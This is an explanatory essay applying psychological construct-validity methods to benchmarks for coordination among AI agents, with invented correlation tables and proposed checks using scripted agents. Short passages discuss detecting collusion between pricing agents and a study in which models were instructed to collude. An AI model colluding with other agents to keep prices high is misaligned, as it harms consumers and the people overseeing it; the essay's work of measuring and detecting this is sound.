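Psychologists can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have spent decades developing methods to judge from indirect evidence whether a test measures them. Coordination raises a similar problem, because high team rewards and high prices each have several possible causes. Researchers can use the psychologists' methods to test a proposed measure of coordination, but the methods don't supply a ready-made one.

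### A network of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic account of construct validity, describes a hypothetical questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A researcher can use the questionnaire to predict sweating without a theory of what it measures. But if its designer says it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too.

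The two readings lead to different predictions. If the questionnaire measures anxiety, high-scoring students should also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after an electric shock, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to students' career aims. In the example, the predictions about anxiety hold and the one about ambition fails. Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of predicted relations a nomological network.

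A network helps only people who accept it. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one of them that a test of aggression is valid and the other that it isn't. Economists who define collusion by the threat of punishment and computer scientists who define it by high prices can disagree about a test of collusion for the same reason.

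Cronbach and Meehl also recommend examining how a score comes about. In some "empathy" tests of the time, a judge watched somebody briefly and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge saw people in general, so a high score wasn't evidence of reading a particular person well. The blind agents in the Prediction Game succeeded in the same way, by predicting their partners' habitual moves without observing them.

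### When tests agree too much

Every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives an example from a study of schoolchildren. When the children rated their classmates, the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, which shows that the method affected the scores more than the trait did.

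Campbell and Fiske therefore propose measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. They look for four things:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait agree well above zero.
2. They agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They agree more than measures of different traits that share a method.
4. The traits are related to each other in the same pattern under every method.

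Construct-validity methods use both convergent and discriminant evidence. A test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests meant to measure something else. In 1936, the psychologist R. L. Thorndike found this problem in a test of social intelligence. Three of its parts had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another, but 0.33 with differently designed parts of a test of general mental alertness. The results gave no evidence of a separate social ability. A coordination benchmark would fail in the same way if its scores mostly reflected each agent's individual skill.

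### Is validity about evidence or causes?

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two main ways a test can go wrong. It can cover too little of the property it is meant to measure, as a count of handoffs does when it misses a cook who helps by stepping aside. Its scores can also reflect something other than that property, which can make the test too easy or too hard. One of Messick's examples of irrelevant ease is a sight-reading test in which the musician already knows the piece well. The StarCraft maps that blind agents can win are easy in much the same way. The cluttered counters that confused Overcooked agents are an irrelevant difficulty, because they lowered the scores of agents that might have been able to respond to a partner.

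Messick also argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. The same win rate can be good evidence that a team wins battles and poor evidence that its soldiers respond to one another. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turns this idea into a procedure, in which researchers first state the claims behind an interpretation and then evaluate them. To conclude from a benchmark score that an agent responds to its partners, one might have to defend these claims:

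- The score describes the agent's behaviour in the test games correctly.
- The agent would get a similar score if it took the test again.
- It would do about as well with other partners and in other tasks.
- Its choices changed because of what its partner did or knew.

Cross-play provides evidence about other partners, but even a perfect cross-play score does not establish the last claim, and the whole argument is no stronger than its least-supported step.

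Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, prefer a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation isn't enough. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size isn't a valid test of vocabulary. Borsboom and colleagues want researchers to study how the property produces the score. On a map that a script can win, the property may not affect the score, since a team that responds and a team that doesn't can both win every battle.

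### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these ideas to the study of fairness in computer systems. As *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains, they separate reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) from validity, which they treat as a matter of degree and divide into seven parts. Two of these parts are whether a measure covers all relevant aspects of the property and whether it supports hypotheses researchers already have good reason to believe.

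*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of language-model benchmarks. It started with 46,114 conference papers, and twenty-nine experts then examined the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark.

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the property they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (of those that gave one) | 47.8% |
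| Treated the property as having several parts | 61.2% |
| Chose test items only because they were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Compared the results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The last figure is a generous count because it includes papers that only suggested their design was closer to what users want. The percentages are also approximate, because agreement between two reviewers on a sample of 46 papers averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

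Bean and colleagues advise researchers to define the property precisely, measure its parts separately and control for unrelated abilities. If the definition is disputed, it can help to state what doesn't count. For example, they suggest that a definition of reasoning exclude repeating memorised answers. A coordination benchmark could likewise exclude replaying a script.

Benchmarks for teams of language models need such controls too. *TeamBench* (2026) points out that if designers assign roles only through instructions, one agent can take over every role. The results then don't separate coordination from obedience to the prompt.

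*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and compared how the 48 benchmarks with usable results ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with other reasoning benchmarks, so the rankings gave little evidence of two separate abilities. Benchmarks that shared an answer format also tended to rank the models similarly, and this effect was about twice as strong as that of sharing a property (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

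One benchmark in the study, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with a difference of 0.15 between the average correlations (95% confidence interval: 0.07 to 0.23).

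Some benchmarks did better, including OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Its results agreed far more with other tests of excessive refusal than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability. Stronger models do better on everything, which could make all the capability benchmarks agree. The same could easily happen with coordination benchmarks.

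Safety tests for agents have the opposite problem, because their rankings of models barely agree. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ranked twelve models on four benchmarks. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.10, while four random rankings would average 0.25. However, the benchmarks cover three different risks, so the models may be safe in some ways and not in others.

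### What should change a coordination score?

A validity study of coordination can start with the property defined earlier: an agent responds to its partner if it chooses differently because of what the partner does or knows. This definition leads to predictions about any proposed score. In a kitchen where only the partner can see the recipe, for example, they might be:

| Change | Effect on a score for responding |
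|---|---|
| Train the agent with partners whose habits vary | Should usually rise |
| Hide the partner and everything it does from the agent | Should fall to zero |
| Replace the agent with a recording of its own moves | Should fall to zero |
| Make the agent faster at carrying and chopping | Should stay the same |
| Change the partner's speed but not its signals | Should stay the same |
| Rename the ingredients for both cooks | Should stay the same |

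Team reward gets several of these wrong. It rises when either cook becomes faster. It also stays the same when recordings replace both agents, if the game always starts the same way and involves no chance. The blind StarCraft agents exposed this weakness.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers have 40 agents trained with many methods and want to know whether cross-play measures how well an agent responds to its partner or just its individual skill. Following Campbell and Fiske, they measure each trait in two ways.

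In cross-play, each agent cooks with unfamiliar partners. Its responsiveness score is the share of dishes that are correct when only the partner can see the recipe. Its skill score is the number of dishes made when both cooks can see the recipe.

The changed-partner test places each agent next to a scripted cook at saved moments in a game. The researchers run each moment twice, with the cook signalling onion soup in one run and tomato soup in the other. They score responsiveness by how much more often the agent fetches onions after the onion signal than after the tomato signal. To measure skill, they show the agent the recipe, stop the scripted cook and time how long the agent takes to finish the soup alone.

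All the correlations below are invented. The numbers in brackets show how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself, and the bold numbers compare two measures of the same trait. This pattern would support using cross-play as a measure of responding:

| | Responding, cross-play | Skill, cross-play | Responding, changed partner | Skill, changed partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding, cross-play | (0.85) | | | |
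| Skill, cross-play | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
| Responding, changed partner | **0.65** | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Skill, changed partner | 0.20 | **0.70** | 0.30 | (0.90) |

The two measures of responding correlate at 0.65. Each correlates less strongly with skill, whether skill is measured by the same method (0.35 and 0.30) or a different one (0.20 and 0.15). Agents that do well with strangers also tend to react to a changed signal, and skill explains little of this agreement.

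The next pattern would show that the cross-play score tracks skill:

| | Responding, cross-play | Skill, cross-play | Responding, changed partner | Skill, changed partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding, cross-play | (0.85) | | | |
| Skill, cross-play | 0.80 | (0.90) | | |
| Responding, changed partner | **0.15** | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Skill, changed partner | 0.60 | **0.70** | 0.25 | (0.90) |

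The 0.80 correlation could come from using the same strangers and the same scoring in both cross-play measures. The most informative correlation is the 0.60 between the cross-play score for responding and how fast agents cook alone. The same score has a correlation of only 0.15 with how agents react to a changed signal. If we define responding as independent of skill, at least 36% of the variation in the cross-play score (0.60 squared) is unrelated to responding. Cronbach and Meehl use the same calculation for a test of creativity that correlates with knowledge.

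Both measures of responding give consistent results when repeated in this example, so random error can't explain why they disagree. Real tests may be less reliable. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) compares 54 pairs of runs by teams of coding agents, using the same prompts and model within each pair. Paired runs had similar results when the task fixed how the agents had to work together, and differed much more when it didn't. Tests may therefore be least reliable on the tasks that reveal most about coordination.

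Forty agents is also a small sample. A correlation of 0.65 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.80, and one of 0.35 an interval of about 0.04 to 0.60, so the difference between them could be partly due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because agents from the same training method resemble one another. Desai and colleagues allow for a similar problem by resampling whole families of models instead of single models. The table also can't properly test whether the traits are related in the same pattern under every method, because two traits give only one relation to compare.

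### Agents whose answers we already know

The second table shows that the two measures of responding disagree, but not which one is wrong. One way to find out is to test agents whose behaviour is already known. Psychologists do this with groups of people. For example, the designers of a scale for attitudes to the church checked that members scored differently from people who didn't attend. Cronbach and Meehl expect only a rough match, since some people who go to church aren't very enthusiastic about it.

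AI researchers can be stricter, because they can build an agent that receives no information about its partner. Such an agent can't respond to its partner, so any score that suggests it does is wrong. The L/R game provides a simple check. Each cross-play figure is a policy's average with the other four in the earlier table.

| | Always L | LRLR… | Copier, starts R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play score out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
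| Average cross-play score out of 10 | 7.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Next moves that change if the partner's last move changes | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Only the changed-partner test separates the copier from the scripts. Researchers could also build agents that copy their partner with probability q and otherwise play L. If they hold each agent's random draws fixed, the share of changed moves should be q. This would test Borsboom and colleagues' causal condition directly, by changing the property and observing the score.

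The set of known cases should include some that could fool the test:

- An agent that follows a lamp reacts to its surroundings but not to its partner, so it should score zero.
- An agent that tosses a coin often plays differently in a second run, whatever its partner does. To avoid counting this as a response, the researchers need to compare many runs with the partner's move changed and many with it unchanged.
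- An agent that freezes whenever something unfamiliar happens does choose differently because of its partner, but not in a useful way. A benchmark has to specify whether any change counts or only one that helps.

A scripted team is hardest to detect when it replays a recording of a responsive team. The two teams' games are identical, as with the copiers and the constant script in the L/R game, so any score based only on the record of a game must be the same for both.

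This matters for benchmarks that score how smoothly a team works. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 897 simulated household tasks. It scores success and also how well agents divide the work, follow the right order, share tools or hand over objects. It includes a task only if a reference policy with privileged information solves it and gets a nearly perfect coordination score. This check shows that a good team can score high, but it doesn't test whether a scripted team would score low. If the task always started the same way and the simulator involved no chance, a replay of the reference solution would get the same score. A model that solves a new task has not memorised that solution, so its score is still evidence of planning, but not evidence that the agents responded to each other while carrying out the plan.

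### Known cases for collusion

For collusion, the known cases should include sellers that compete, sellers that have failed to learn that undercutting would pay, and sellers with a built-in punishment rule. In the market with only a low price of 1.473 and a high price of 1.925, the measures described earlier should give these results:

| Sellers | Price | Reacts to its rival? | Gain from undercutting for one round | Long-run gain from the best alternative plan |
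|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge the low price | low | no | none | none |
| Always charge the high price | high | no | 0.030 | 0.030 per round |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | high | yes | 0.030 | none, if the seller is patient |

The price alone separates only the competitive sellers from the others, and the one-round gain used in a regret audit does no better. A reaction to the rival identifies the punishers here, but competitive sellers may also react in a market with more prices. The long-run gain, which the pricing audit calculated for Q-learning agents, shows whether the rival's response makes undercutting unprofitable.

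Language models have no table of strategies from which to calculate this gain. Researchers could instead let another program search for the most profitable way to play against a fixed copy of the model. Any extra profit the program found would be a lower bound on the possible gain, but finding none wouldn't prove that the model punishes undercutting.

Two measures can both pass a check with known cases and still disagree on other cases. In the COLOSSEUM experiments, the judge's score and the coalition advantage could each detect an instruction to collude, but they differed on which models were affected most.

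### Is coordination one property?

All of this assumes that there is a single property to measure. Chen and colleagues applied their four coordination scores to the same 897 attempts by one model, GPT-5.6-sol, and found that correlations between the scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.16. They conclude that the scores capture largely separate aspects of coordination. The result shows that an attempt can go well in one respect and badly in another. But because all the attempts came from one model, it doesn't show whether models that are good at sharing tools also tend to be good at handovers. Researchers would have to correlate the scores across many models to find that out.

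In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) measure interference between agents, completion of joint tasks, division of labour and efficiency separately, rather than using a single coordination score. In their experiments, teams with almost the same reward sometimes differed considerably on these measures. No one measure is enough, because agents may avoid interfering with each other simply by doing very little.

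A benchmark can still combine several properties if its makers say so. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not be related, so its users can't infer one sign from another. A narrower term such as "responding to a partner" removes some of the ambiguity, but researchers may have to split it up too. The audit of 37 scenarios had to separate even simultaneous from directed coordination, and an agent that reads its partner's signals well may still ignore a partner that needs to get past.

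### Can correlations replace experiments?

Borsboom and colleagues' criticism applies to the worked table. Two measures of responding could agree because both depend on something else, such as good eyesight in the game or general ability. Adding individual skill to the table helps rule out one such explanation, but there may be others that nobody has measured.

The older accounts draw on more than correlations. Cronbach and Meehl consider a retest more informative after an experimental change than after an ordinary lapse of time. Messick thinks that experiments and studies of how people arrive at their answers probably reveal more than patterns of correlation. These writers differ from Borsboom and colleagues mainly over what the word "validity" means, and all of them would have reason to prefer a changed-partner test to a correlation between two benchmark scores.

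But an experiment can be too narrow. If an agent reacts to one onion signal in one kitchen, we still know very little about what it will do elsewhere. Correlations across tasks and methods can show whether agents that react to this signal also tend to respond in other situations. It would be sensible to first establish by experiment that a measure detects responses, then use correlations to find out how far the results generalise.

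### Will anyone do the work?

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity also gets little attention in AI evaluation.

The computing time required depends on the method. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end GPUs to collect their results. They have released the data, so benchmark designers can test a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the rankings using fairly little computing time. No equivalent dataset seems to exist for coordination, which would require many trained agents and results for every pairing of them.

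Checks with known cases take much less work. In a simple game, an always-L agent and a copier take a few lines of code each. For a larger game, researchers can use a recording they already have as the scripted team. A capable responsive partner is harder to write for a complicated game like StarCraft, but researchers can still run the scripted half of the check. If a replayed recording gets a high coordination score, the designers can find the problem before they start a larger study.
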